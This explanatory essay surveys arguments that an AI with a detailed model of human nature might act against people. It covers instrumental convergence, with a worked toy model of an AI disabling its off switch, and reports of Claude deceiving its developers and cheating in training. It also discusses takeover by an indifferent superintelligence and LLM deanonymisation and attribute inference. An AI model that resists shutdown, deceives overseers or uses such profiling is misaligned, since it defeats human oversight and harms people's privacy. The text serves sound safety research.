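# Arguments that an AI with a detailed model of human nature could turn against humanity

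## The worry and how writers on loss of control frame it

Some artificial intelligence (AI) researchers think that a sufficiently capable system might act against the people who built it, or against people in general. Several arguments for this depend on what the system knows about people. Today's leading systems, which hundreds of millions of people use every week, learn from a vast amount of human writing. They acquire a human model, meaning whatever inside an AI lets it predict what people do, believe, want or approve of. One fear is that this model could turn an AI against humanity. Another is that it would make an AI with an unrelated aim much harder to stop.

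In its popular form the worry is a short story. A machine studies people, reads about their wars, slaughterhouses and broken treaties, dislikes what it finds, and acts. The story runs several claims together, and they are easier to examine one at a time:

1. The AI acquires a detailed human model.
2. The model yields a verdict about people (they are cruel) or a forecast (they will attack, or go back on their word).
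3. The verdict or forecast gives the AI a reason to act against them.
4. The AI is able to do so.

Most of the difficulty is in getting from the second step to the third, which always requires a further premise about what the AI wants. A prison psychologist, for example, may know the worst about an inmate and still wish him well. An AI that concludes people are cruel has a reason to turn against them only if it cares about cruelty in a way that makes getting rid of people look like the remedy. If it predicts that people will switch it off, that gives it a reason only if it has some use for staying on. The arguments differ in the source of this premise.

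The arguments also differ in the role that knowledge of people plays. It can give an AI a motive, as when the AI concludes that humans are wicked and should be removed. It can also supply a pattern to copy. An AI that has absorbed many stories about murderous machines might behave like one without holding any opinion about humanity. Or the knowledge can be a means to an end, just as a swindler uses an understanding of lonely people to take their savings.

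These arguments give different roles to an AI's knowledge of human nature. In one, the knowledge gives the AI a motive by leading it to condemn humanity morally. In another, it leads the AI to expect that humans will attack it or break an agreement, which is only part of a motive, since an expected attack matters only to a system with something to lose. A third argument is that the AI could follow the pattern of hostile machines in books and films without making any moral judgment about humanity. In a fourth, the AI uses its knowledge to manipulate people in pursuit of some other goal, which helps explain how it could act against them but not why it would. An objection that defeats one of these arguments may not affect the others. For example, proof that an AI would never form moral opinions would not address the worry that it might deceive its operators to get more computing power.

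### Training, goals and misalignment

All these arguments refer to what an AI wants, but it is not obvious what that could mean. The systems at issue are mostly language models. Developers make them in stages, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed.

A language model is a neural network, a very large set of simple calculating units joined by connections whose adjustable strengths are called weights. In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, much of it from the internet. The network predicts the text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after errors to improve later predictions. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The network learns about human nature from the text, which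 people wrote and which is very often about people, without anyone entering those facts by hand.

A model that has only been pretrained can continue almost any piece of writing in almost any voice, but it is not yet a useful assistant. Developers therefore give it further training, called post-training. They show it examples of the answers they want, and they use reinforcement learning, which involves scoring the model's outputs and adjusting its weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may reflect the preferences of human raters, or a program may check whether a calculation or a piece of code is correct. Developers can then add software that gives the model a memory, a web browser and the use of a computer. The result is an agent, which pursues a task over many steps with little supervision.

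An AI agent's goal can mean the instruction it receives, such as to book a flight. The arguments about AI turning on people concern something less visible, a tendency left by training to steer towards certain outcomes across many situations, whatever the instruction. Nobody writes this kind of goal into the weights, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that "goals" in general-purpose models are neither well understood nor directly observable. The claim that an AI wants to stay switched on is therefore a prediction about how it will behave, which can be right whether or not the system wants anything in the way a person does.

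A system is misaligned when its goals or behaviour conflict with what developers, users or society intend. This can happen in two well-studied ways. First, the people training the system may reward the wrong thing. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report*, raters short of time judged an AI's summaries, and the system learned to write more convincing but less accurate ones, some with invented quotations. Second, the rewards may be right but the system may learn the wrong lesson from them. Researchers rewarded an agent for picking up a coin in a video game, where the coin always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent walked past it to the old spot. That was a small, narrow system, and in early 2025 there was little evidence that such mistaken lessons caused much of the misalignment in general-purpose models.

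The same survey gives an everyday example that matters more for a system that knows its overseers well. A dog whose owner scolds it for jumping on the sofa may learn to stay off altogether, or only while the owner is at home. The owner sees the same behaviour either way. The dog can learn the second lesson only if it can tell when someone is watching.

### What loss of control means

A misaligned system may be only a nuisance, but loss of control is much more serious. Bengio and colleagues define it as a condition in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. People could lose control passively, by handing over more and more decisions to systems too fast or too opaque to check. Most of the literature, and all of the worry about an AI that turns against humanity, concerns active loss of control, in which the system itself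 undermines the people overseeing it.

Bengio and colleagues name three conditions for active loss of control: the system must have the capabilities to undermine human control, it must have a propensity to use them that way, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. An agent with access to cloud computing could try to copy itself to new machines, while a chatbot that answers customers' complaints does not have that opportunity. They discuss how a harmful propensity might come from people who deliberately instruct a system to escape control, or from misalignment through faulty rewards or faulty lessons. They do not describe it coming from an AI's judgment of humanity.

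The *International AI Safety Report* includes knowledge of people among capabilities. Its table of seven abilities relevant to loss of control includes theory of mind (the ability to infer and predict people's beliefs, motives and reasoning) and persuasion (the ability to convince people to do or believe things). The 2025 edition also lists both, in a longer table of ten. A note in both editions says that the entries describe only outward behaviour and assume nothing about whether a machine has experiences. The report also says that capabilities alone do not justify the concern, and that someone who predicts loss of control must give a reason to think the system would use its abilities for harmful ends.

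*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists persuasion among the abilities that could undermine control and does not mention theory of mind. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, also include persuasion but not theory of mind among the eight properties they examine. Their definition of loss of control, however, makes understanding people part of control. Following the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, they distinguish a system that obeys orders to the letter from one that works out what the person giving the order probably wants. For example, a household robot told to clear the table should not throw the plates away. Because literal obedience is itself dangerous, control over any capable system has to be of the second kind. Loss of control occurs when this kind of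 control fails and developers can no longer reliably predict or steer what the system does. On this definition, a system with a poor grasp of human intentions is already hard to control, so the ability that the popular worry treats as the danger is also part of what makes an AI governable.

Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some think outcomes as severe as human extinction are plausible. Others think that AI will never gain the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave, and where people will deploy them. Based on evidence published before December 2025, they judged that the systems of that time could not yet cause loss of control. They also reported that the length of tasks AI agents could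 complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019, which means their judgement needs frequent review.

Uuk and colleagues assessed the quality of the evidence for loss of control rather than its likelihood. They graded 19 studies on whether each measured what it claimed to, covered the whole ability in question, and would hold outside the laboratory. They graded loss of control "weakly plausible" overall, meaning that supporting evidence exists but has serious gaps. They gave persuasion and self-preservation the same grade, each on a small or narrow base of evidence. No study scored high on whether its findings would carry over to real use. The models studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, and the grade describes the state of the experiments more than the systems now in use.

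### Instrumental convergence

The standard explanation of why an AI might turn against humanity without disliking it is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent the same intermediate aims. Thorstad, a critic of the idea, credits it in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who wrote about it in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose best-known treatment of it is a 2014 book.

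1. A capable agent has some final goal. It could be nearly anything, if one accepts the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Some conditions raise the chance of success for a very wide range of goals. The agent does better if it stays in operation, has more resources and better technology, and suffers no interference.
3. A capable agent will recognise this and pursue those conditions as intermediate aims.
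4. People hold most of the resources, and can interfere or switch the agent off. An agent that pursues the conditions far enough comes into conflict with them.

The usual example is a machine whose only goal is to fetch coffee. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee while it is off.

A little arithmetic shows where knowledge of people comes in. Suppose the machine succeeds with probability *p* if nobody interferes, and its overseer will switch it off with probability *q*. If it leaves the switch alone, its chance of delivering the coffee is *p*(1 − *q*). Suppose it can instead try to disable the switch, that the attempt works with probability *s*, and that the overseer certainly shuts it down if the attempt fails. Its chance is then *ps*. The attempt improves the odds by *p*(*s* + *q* − 1). Let *c* stand for how much the machine cares about not overriding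 people, measured against a delivered coffee worth 1. It makes the attempt when

*p*(*s* + *q* − 1) > *c*.

Suppose a machine has no such scruple, so that *c* is zero, and let *p* be 0.9 and *q* be 0.1. If *s*, its chance of getting away with the attempt, is 0.8, trying would lower its chance of success by about nine percentage points, so it leaves the switch alone. With a better human model, it can predict when the overseer will be distracted and what excuse she will believe, and *s* rises to 0.95. The attempt would now raise its chance of success by four and a half points, so it goes ahead. Its only goal is still coffee, and it has formed no opinion of the overseer beyond these predictions.

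In the standard account, the human model is a capability that sharpens the estimate of *q* and raises *s*. It supplies no motive, because it does not create the value of the coffee or set the level of *c*. Even the forecast that people may switch the machine off matters only because the machine has coffee to fetch. The popular worry adds the claim that learning about people could change *c* itself, perhaps pushing it below zero, so that the AI would act against people even when this hindered whatever else it was doing.

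The standard argument has to assume that *c* in the toy case is zero, so that any advantage is enough. Thorstad objects that the argument depends heavily on this assumption. He distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help him with many of his own goals, he observes, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, and he thinks its defenders have mostly argued for the first. They might reply that nobody yet knows how to guarantee scruples like his in a machine. Thorstad grants that some misalignment will occur but denies that anyone has shown it will be extreme enough to lead to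 catastrophe.

Some researchers have tried to prove a version of the thesis mathematically. In the best-known model, by Alexander Turner and colleagues, power is the ability to reach valuable states in the future, and most possible reward functions favour keeping options open, which a machine cannot do once it has been shut down. The *International AI Safety Report* cautions that some of the key models treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely. Real training does not work this way, so counting possible goals does not directly estimate what an actual system will do. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, concludes that the idea contains some truth but may predict rather little, because one often cannot tell which of an agent's options brings more power without knowing its goals. He makes an exception for agents with a good chance of absolute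 or near-absolute power, which are the ones people worry about most.

*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) adds a point from recent philosophy: agents with different goals may also adopt different intermediate strategies. According to the paper, the criticisms leave the safety concern in place but change what its proponents need to show. This seems right, because many goals give an AI an incentive to resist interference, but how strongly it responds to that incentive depends on the AI.

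### Amodei's weaker claim

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay of 26 January 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, considers how an AI might turn on people. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei places himself between two positions. One holds that AI will do as it is told, and that a takeover is as unlikely as a robot vacuum cleaner turning murderous. He thinks the record of deception, blackmail and cheating in tests refutes this. The other holds that training will inevitably produce systems that seek power. In the version he describes, a model practises on a huge variety of tasks, learns that gaining power helps with most of them, and applies that lesson in the real world, which it treats as one more task.

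He rejects the claim that this outcome is inevitable. He writes that the pessimists mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for definitive proof, and that people who do not build AI systems underestimate how often tidy predictions about them fail. He objects in particular to what he sees as a hidden assumption in the argument, that an AI pursues a single, coherent, narrow goal and works out everything else as a means to it. Based on Anthropic's own research, he thinks models are much more complicated. In pretraining they pick up a wide range of personas with humanlike motives and manners, and post-training seems to select among these more than it installs a new goal. Training can also teach a model how to go about a task, so it doesn't have to derive its methods from the goal alone.

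He makes the more modest claim that AI systems develop strange and unwanted behaviours for many reasons, and that some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and some will be destructive. He argues that intelligence, agency, coherence and poor controllability are together enough for serious danger, and that nobody needs to predict exactly how it will arise. He gives several possible examples. A model might base its expectations about its own conduct on science fiction, or take a moral idea to an extreme and condemn humans for how they treat animals. It might conclude that it is playing a video game in which the aim is to eliminate every other player. It might come out of training with a personality that would count as paranoid or violent in a human. Even a desire for power could be a personality trait, as in people who enjoy the idea of being an evil mastermind more than any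 goal the mastermind has.

Two of the possibilities Amodei lists bring back the popular worry, which the standard account left out. In the moral case, the AI reaches a verdict on humanity that gives it a motive, and in the science-fiction case it copies a pattern from fiction. In both, what the system has learned from and about people helps determine what it is disposed to do, so its model of human nature is no longer only a tool. Amodei doesn't estimate how likely any one possibility is, and argues only that the total risk is real and measurable.

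Amodei's evidence comes from Anthropic's tests of its model Claude. In one experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil, and it deceived and undermined Anthropic's employees. In another, Claude learned to cheat in its training environments after being told not to, and then began behaving destructively in other ways. Amodei thinks it had come to see itself as a bad person. The problem went away when researchers instead told Claude that cheating was welcome because it helped them understand the environments. That result is hard to explain if the model was calculating how to gain power, but it fits a model that acts according to the kind of character it takes itself to be. Critics complain that such experiments entrap the model by creating situations that all but call for bad behaviour. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that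 nobody has noticed, and that the cheating experiment used real production environments. His answer supports the claim that such behaviour can happen, but gives little idea of how often it would happen in a better-trained system.

People more worried than Amodei thought he had answered a weak version of their argument. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, calls the single narrow goal a strawman. He quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of AI catastrophe, who explains that theorists imagined a machine that wants only paperclips because one goal is easier to reason about. A machine that wants paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would treat people no better. Mowshowitz adds that power is useful for any goal it does not directly contradict, and especially useful to an agent still unsure of its goals. Whether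 the agent reasons from consequences matters little, he argues, since someone devoted to virtue or duty would also see the good of having more power. He expects the psychological complexity of present models to disappear as they improve, because he sees it as a way of coping with limitations, and he thinks a system without those limitations would in effect just act optimally.

Yudkowsky answers Amodei's point about the number of goals, but not Thorstad's example of the bank robber, who stays at home because other people are among the many things he values. In the coffee example, a machine that also wants staples has more to gain from disabling its off switch and no more reason to spare its overseer, so *c* stays at zero. Humanlike personas matter because they might make *c* large, or negative if the character is cruel. Amodei and Mowshowitz mainly disagree about whether such personas would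 survive a great increase in ability. Mowshowitz argues mostly by comparison with people, who he thinks shed their quirks as they master a field. The comparison seems too narrow to support his view, because people can master a field without changing how they treat others. A chess grandmaster plays closer to the best move than a beginner does, but is no more likely to cheat his friends.

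## What it means for an AI to model human nature

"Knowing human nature" can mean at least four things:

1. A store of facts about individuals, such as where someone lives, what she earns and whom she writes to.
2. A predictor of behaviour, which takes a person and a situation and gives the likely action.
3. A theory of mind, which tracks the beliefs and wishes behind the action.
4. A general assessment of what people are like, for example that they are mostly decent, or that they break promises when it pays.

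In the popular story, the AI dislikes what it learns about people, which means it must have a general assessment of humanity. Nearly all the published measurements concern facts, predictions and theory of mind. Three familiar kinds of system suggest that an AI can have any of these without also having a general assessment.

A video site's recommender system records what each user has watched and predicts what they will click next. It doesn't need a theory of mind to do this, because correlations are enough. For example, people who watch one video about roof repair tend to watch another. A critic might conclude from the recommendations that people are shallow, but the system doesn't need to draw that conclusion to rank videos.

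Suppose programmers tune a chess engine on the games of club players, so that it steers towards positions where they blunder. It may predict human blunders better than a coach can. But it predicts only moves, and would play the same way against a computer that blundered in the same pattern.

A language model that writes a misanthrope's speech is a harder case, because the speech is itself a general assessment of humanity. To write it well, the model needs something like a theory of mind, since it has to infer what the misanthrope believes, what hurt him, and which accusations will sting his audience. But the same model will write an equally convincing reply from the man's kindly sister if asked. The speech therefore shows that the model can infer what a misanthrope would say, but it is little evidence of the model's own view of people, just as Iago's lines are little evidence of Shakespeare's.

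A good enough predictor of individual behavior could also supply a forecast about people in general to an AI that had a use for one. If it gives the right chance of a broken promise for every person in every situation, the average of those chances is how often people break promises. But something still has to choose which people and situations to count, and then compute the average. Getting from "people break one promise in five" to "people are faithless" also takes a standard for how many broken promises are too many, and data about promises do not contain one.

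### Why predicting text produces human models

Developers do not have to ask for a human model, because pretraining rewards one. The next word of a text depends on who is writing it, so the best possible prediction combines two things, a guess about the writer and a guess about what such a writer would put next:

*P*(next word | text so far) = Σ *P*(writer | text so far) × *P*(next word | writer, text so far),

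where the sum runs over all the kinds of people who might have written the text.

Training a model to predict the next word pushes it to distinguish moods when they affect which word comes next, even if nobody has labelled the text by mood. For example, half the letters to a shop might come from angry customers and half from contented ones, with "refund" as the next word at a certain point in 60% of the angry letters and 2% of the contented ones. A model that ignores mood can do no better than assign "refund" a probability of 31% every time. Training penalises a model by the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to what came next. If we score only whether the next word is "refund", this model's average penalty is 0.62. A model that distinguishes the angry letters from the others assigns 60% or 2% as appropriate, which lowers the average penalty to 0.39.

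The same pressure applies to the people in a text. In a story where Anna didn't see her brother move the keys out of a drawer, the next paragraph probably has her looking for them there. A model that keeps track of what Anna knows will predict that paragraph better.

The resulting model of humans may be deep or shallow. The word "unacceptable" may be enough to identify most angry letters, and a model can greatly reduce its penalty by using cues like that before it needs anything resembling the idea of anger. Much of the dispute over the measurements is about whether a model scores well because it has learned such ideas or only the cues.

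### Guesses about who is writing

By 2026, AI agents could sometimes identify people by name from their online posts. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tested this on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so the answers could be checked. The researchers had a model summarise each user's posts, removed names, handles and links, and gave the result to an agent that could search the web. The agent named 226 people correctly and 25 wrongly, and made no guess for nearly all the rest. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

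These people had not been hiding, and Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. They also tried to match sets of posts that the same Reddit user had made in different film communities. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, the system found only 2.8% of the pairs. At the same setting, a similar system matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older technique. Most of that gain came from letting the model reason about a shortlist of candidates.

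This work builds on a simpler experiment that Robin Staab and colleagues published in 2023, in which language models guessed personal attributes from ordinary online posts. *Stop Tracking Me! Proactive Defense Against Attribute Inference Attack in LLMs* (2026) includes a prompt adapted from theirs. The prompt tells the model to act as an expert investigator, gives it one author's Reddit comments, and asks it to reason step by step and then make three guesses at the chosen attribute. Lermen and colleagues agree with Staab's team that models are not necessarily better at this than people. The models use clues that a skilled investigator would also recognise, but they lower the cost. A model can work out many facts about individuals from text when it needs them, so nobody has to collect those facts beforehand.

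A model may also form such guesses without printing them. Researchers look for them with a probe, a simple classifier that tries to recover some fact from the numbers passing through the network as it processes text. *It's How You Ask* (2026) reports probes on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta. The prompts in each pair differed in a gender-associated feature of the writing, and prompts were signed with a man's or a woman's name. A probe could recover the gender of the name at most 72% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and the name had no effect on the model's answers. The writing style left a much stronger trace in the network and did change the answers. So a model can carry information about its user that doesn't affect its answers.

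Two years earlier, *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) had made a larger claim about another Meta model, Llama-2-Chat-13B. The researchers used language models to play invented users in 13,900 conversations. To each conversation they added an unfinished sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is", or the same with gender, education or social class. They then trained probes to identify the attribute from the network's activity at the end of that sentence. On conversations not used to train the probes, accuracy was 94 to 98% across the four attributes. The researchers also altered the activity to make the network treat the user as, for example, older or poorer. Over 30 questions for each attribute, GPT-4 correctly identified the direction of the change from the chatbot's answers at least 93%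 of the time. In one case, the chatbot had offered both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's class to low, it answered that there were no direct flights.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that a high probe score can mean very little. An invented child may mention homework, and a classifier that had never looked inside the network could then guess her age from the words. Garg proposes reading every score against a floor, which is what simple features of the input already predict, and a ceiling, which is the best that anything could do with the full input. The useful figure is the share of the gap that the probe recovers:

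(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor).

When he applied this kind of baseline to the user attributes, the wording alone predicted them about as well as the probes had, so the probes' scores don't show whether the network has a model of the user. The altered answers are better evidence, because the wording of a conversation can't explain why a change inside the network removes flights from its answers. But the researchers made large changes inside the network, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how much a guess about the user's class affects an ordinary chat.

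### Simulating particular people

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) examines how well an AI can predict what a given person will say. Its current version uses Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026. An AI interviewer spoke with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their life stories and their views on society. The participants also took surveys and played economic games for real money, then did both again two weeks later. The researchers gave the model different amounts of information about each person, told it to imitate that person, and compared its answers with the person's own on 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running study of American attitudes.

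| Source of the answers | Share matching the participant |
|---|---|
| Always the most common answer | 59.3% |
| Model given demographics only | 60.4% |
| Model given survey answers to other questions | 69.3% |
| Model given the interview | 69.4% |
| Model given interview and survey | 72.8% |
| The participant, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Garg's way of reading a score also works here, with the most common answer as the floor and people's own consistency as the rough ceiling. On that scale, demographics recover about 5% of the gap and the fullest simulation about two thirds. Knowing a person's age, sex, race and party improves the model's predictions only slightly over assuming she is typical, while two hours of conversation with her improves them a good deal.

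The 2024 version of the study is usually cited for a figure of 85%. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that this score was relative, meaning the simulations matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own answers two weeks later. On the same scale, always giving the most common answer to the current questions would score about 75%.

Other attempts to simulate individuals have been less accurate. *Who are you?* (2026) cites an evaluation of "digital twins", simulations of specific people, built from more than 500 answers per person. Across 164 outcomes, the twins' responses correlated with the real person's at only 0.20, modestly better than a model with no information about the person. Wang and Siu (2026), in *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery*, interviewed office workers about how they worked and had simulations of them judge ideas for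 new AI products. The simulations roughly matched the overall spread of opinion but not individual workers' opinions. The questions may partly explain why Park and colleagues got better results, since a life story is more relevant to someone's religion and politics than to their opinion of an unfamiliar product.

*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) warns that a model's predictions can seem to reflect individuals when they reflect only the population. Most people are near the middle on most personality traits, so a model that rates everyone as average makes small errors overall without distinguishing one person from another. Many of the models tested did roughly this. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, but only for some traits.

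### Centaur and its critics

The interview studies mostly predict what people say about themselves. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, published in *Nature* in 2025, introduces Centaur, a model that predicts what people do, at least in a psychology laboratory. A team led by Marcel Binz and Eric Schulz in Munich built it by further training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on transcripts of 160 experiments. In these experiments, some 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices, for example between slot machines or lotteries.

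The researchers held back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur's average penalty on those people's choices, using the same logarithmic measure as in the example of the letters, was 0.44, compared with 0.56 for specialised models from cognitive science and 0.58 for the original Llama. This means Centaur typically gave a probability of about 64% to what the person did, against 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment. It also kept its lead when the researchers replaced the spaceships in one game's story with magic carpets, and when they added a third option to a game that normally has two.

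In September 2026, a team including some of Centaur's makers and one of its critics showed that the model can help show how people think. In *Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science*, Jagadish, Strittmatter and colleagues (2026) set up a loop in which AI agents invented theories of how people choose between two products and tested them on choices simulated by Centaur. After 25 rounds, the researchers checked the two surviving theories against ten experiments on real people. The better one had a mean squared error of 0.021, compared with 0.110 and 0.161 for two classic theories and 0.018 for the best theories that the same kind of loop found using human participants. The researchers argue that a simulator can be wrong in many ways and still be used to pick the better of two theories, as long as it correctly simulates the behaviour on which the theories disagree.

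The criticisms concern why Centaur fits human behaviour so well. Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, took the four tasks on which Centaur did best and either removed the instructions or replaced them with an order always to answer J. A system that followed that order would have answered J every time and stopped resembling the human participants. Centaur's predictions got worse, but were still better than the specialised models' on all four tasks. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on statistical cues in the sequence of answers, such as whether people tend to repeat their last choice or switch.

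Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, distinguish predicting a person's next choice from behaving like that person unaided. They used a game with two options, where the better option becomes the worse one halfway through. The rule "same as last time" predicts nearly every choice a sensible player makes, because such players seldom switch. But when the rule plays by itself, it keeps choosing the same option after the rewards change. Centaur predicted choices well in this game, but when it played alone it adapted only weakly, and in some runs not at all. Binz and colleagues had reported that on another task, Centaur playing alone earned about as much as people and explored in a similar way. Namazova and colleagues found that it did not explore more when it had more turns left, which is the effect the task was designed to measure.

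Two other papers object to calling Centaur a model of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) points out that comparing only outputs would rate a thinking system and an unthinking one as equivalent. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is on the way to becoming a unified model of behaviour that contains no cognition. If so, Centaur predicts behaviour without a theory of mind, like the chess engine but over a much wider range. The distinction matters a great deal to psychologists, but it is less comforting to anyone overseeing an AI, because a system that only predicts behaviour may still predict when its overseer will be distracted.

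### Theory-of-mind tests

Psychologists test for a theory of mind in children with stories about false beliefs. In one story, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to a box. The psychologist then asks the child where Sally will look for the marble when she comes back. A child who answers "the box" has not yet grasped that Sally can believe something untrue.

Current tests for language models go beyond this story. *CogToM* (2026) has 46 task types and more than 8,000 items in two languages, and the 22 models tested, including GPT-5.1, varied considerably in their results. The debate began in 2023, when the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that models such as GPT-3.5 passed the classic tests although nobody had trained them to. Critics replied that small changes to a story made models fail, which suggests that they had matched a familiar pattern without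 working out what Sally believes.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), which reviews the debate, describes a harder test on which GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B did only slightly better than chance. In another test, models playing a role stated their thoughts before each line of dialogue, and even strong models did worse than people, particularly with false beliefs. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B date from 2024, so their scores are weak evidence of what the best systems can now do.

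The review also describes a gap between inferring what someone believes and acting on that inference, which newer models would not close just by getting more answers right. A model might correctly answer that Sally thinks the marble is in the basket, but then give her directions that assume she knows it is in the box. A question-and-answer test would miss this failure. Experiments on persuasion come closer to testing whether a model can use what it infers about people.

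### From prediction to a view of humanity

In all of these studies, a model does well when its output matches the person or character in question. The General Social Survey, for example, asks Americans whether most people can be trusted or whether one can't be too careful. A model has to give the first answer for a trusting participant and the second for a wary one, using the same weights. In Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy*, Joon Sung Park described this as the model trying to role-play the person it had just interviewed.

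A fixed opinion of humanity would lower a model's score if it affected the answers. High scores therefore suggest that any such opinion mostly stays out of the model's imitations, though the model could still have one. To find a settled view, researchers would have to question the model without assigning it a character, vary the wording and the setting, and check whether its assessment stays the same. They would also have to check whether that assessment affects how the model treats people when nobody has raised the subject. Attempts to measure models' preferences over human lives are closer to this kind of test than anything described above.

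In the economic games that Park and colleagues used, players decide whether to share money, trust a stranger or pay into a common pot. The simulated players came closer than the real ones to the choices that would earn them the most, and giving the model interviews and surveys did not correct this. The model may have learned this behavior from the many textbooks in which players of such games care only about money, so the result is weak evidence that it has a low opinion of people in general. But even without any opinion of people, an AI that relied on these predictions when dealing with them would expect them to be more selfish than they are.

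## Whether understanding people gives an AI a reason to harm or protect them

Expecting people to be selfish does not by itself give an AI a reason to hurt them. An AI could also know how much people love their children without being disposed to protect those children. People who fear an AI that understands humanity and people who hope for one both think that something turns such knowledge into a motive to harm or protect, but they disagree about what it is.

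### Knowing what people value and valuing it

A con man who courts a lonely widow for her savings has to learn that she misses being asked about her day, that her children seldom call, and that she longs to feel needed again. He may know what she values better than her children do, but he uses that knowledge to empty her account, and understanding her even better would only help him steal more.

Understanding people does not by itself give an AI a reason to harm or protect them. A thief who preys on a widow may know that she is vain and that she lies to her friends about how often her children visit. He doesn't hate her for this, and he would be sorry to see her lose her vanity, because he uses it to steal from her. A hospice nurse might know the same things about her and sit up with her all night. The thief and the nurse treat her differently because they want different things, and learning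 more about her would not make them agree.

The general form of this point is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that intelligence and final goals can vary independently in artificial minds, with some caveats. Intelligence here means roughly skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. A model of human nature is therefore part of an AI's intelligence, not its goals, even when it predicts what people value.

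The thesis is about which combinations are possible, not which ones training tends to produce. Tarsney gives it a modest role in the argument for catastrophe: training a system to be very good at working out means to ends does not guarantee that it will care about human welfare or the moral good, or that it will be averse to power. The con man is good evidence for this modest claim but poor evidence about how often knowledge occurs without care, because most people who notice a widow's loneliness don't rob her.

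One objection is that the con man doesn't fully understand his victim, and that he would stop if he really grasped what she will feel when she opens her bank statement. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, discuss a similar hope about AI in an online supplement, *Curiosity Isn’t Convergent*. They imagine an AI that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, and someone who urges it to become the kind of mind that pursues happiness. The AI can simulate its happy future self perfectly, and correctly predicts that this self would never want to change back. But it also predicts that the happy self would spend resources on happiness and make fewer cubes, so it declines. They compare this to offering a person a pill that would make her obsessed with titanium cubes. She has no reason to swallow it, even though her future self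 would be delighted with the result.

The same reasoning applies to pain. The cube-maker could simulate the widow's grief in every detail, but the simulation would affect its decision only if grief affected the supply of cubes. A mind can therefore understand suffering without being moved by it, though it doesn't follow that every AI would be like that. When most people vividly imagine someone's grief, they feel some themselves, and this often changes what they do. A network trained on human writing might have picked up a similar connection.

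*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects more broadly that scenarios like the paperclip machine are highly unrealistic because they assume that intelligence and values are completely separate. In living things the two are connected, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. This seems right about organisms, and it is a fair warning against treating goals as a part that engineers can swap out. But an intelligence can be shaped by values that include no concern for others, just as a cat's intelligence serves the cat's needs and does not benefit mice.

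### The argument from indifference

If knowledge of people supplies no motive, it may seem odd to expect an AI to harm them at all. Soares gives the best-known answer in a blog post, *But why would the AI kill us?*, which concerns an AI far more capable than humanity. His argument has roughly these steps:

1. The AI has a goal that more matter and energy would serve.
2. The goal gives no weight to people, for or against.
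3. People, and the things that keep them alive, contain matter and energy that would yield the AI more than they cost to collect.
4. People might also get in the way, for example by building a rival AI.
5. The AI therefore uses the matter and energy or removes the obstacle, and people die.

A natural objection to the third step is that the Earth holds a tiny share of the solar system's energy, so an AI might as well leave it alone and mine asteroids. Soares replies that an indifferent AI could take both the sun's energy and the biosphere's, and that if it enclosed the sun in collectors, the Earth would freeze even if the AI never attacked anyone. On the fourth step, he argues that people who had just built one superintelligence could build another, and that killing them would be easier than watching clever opponents forever.

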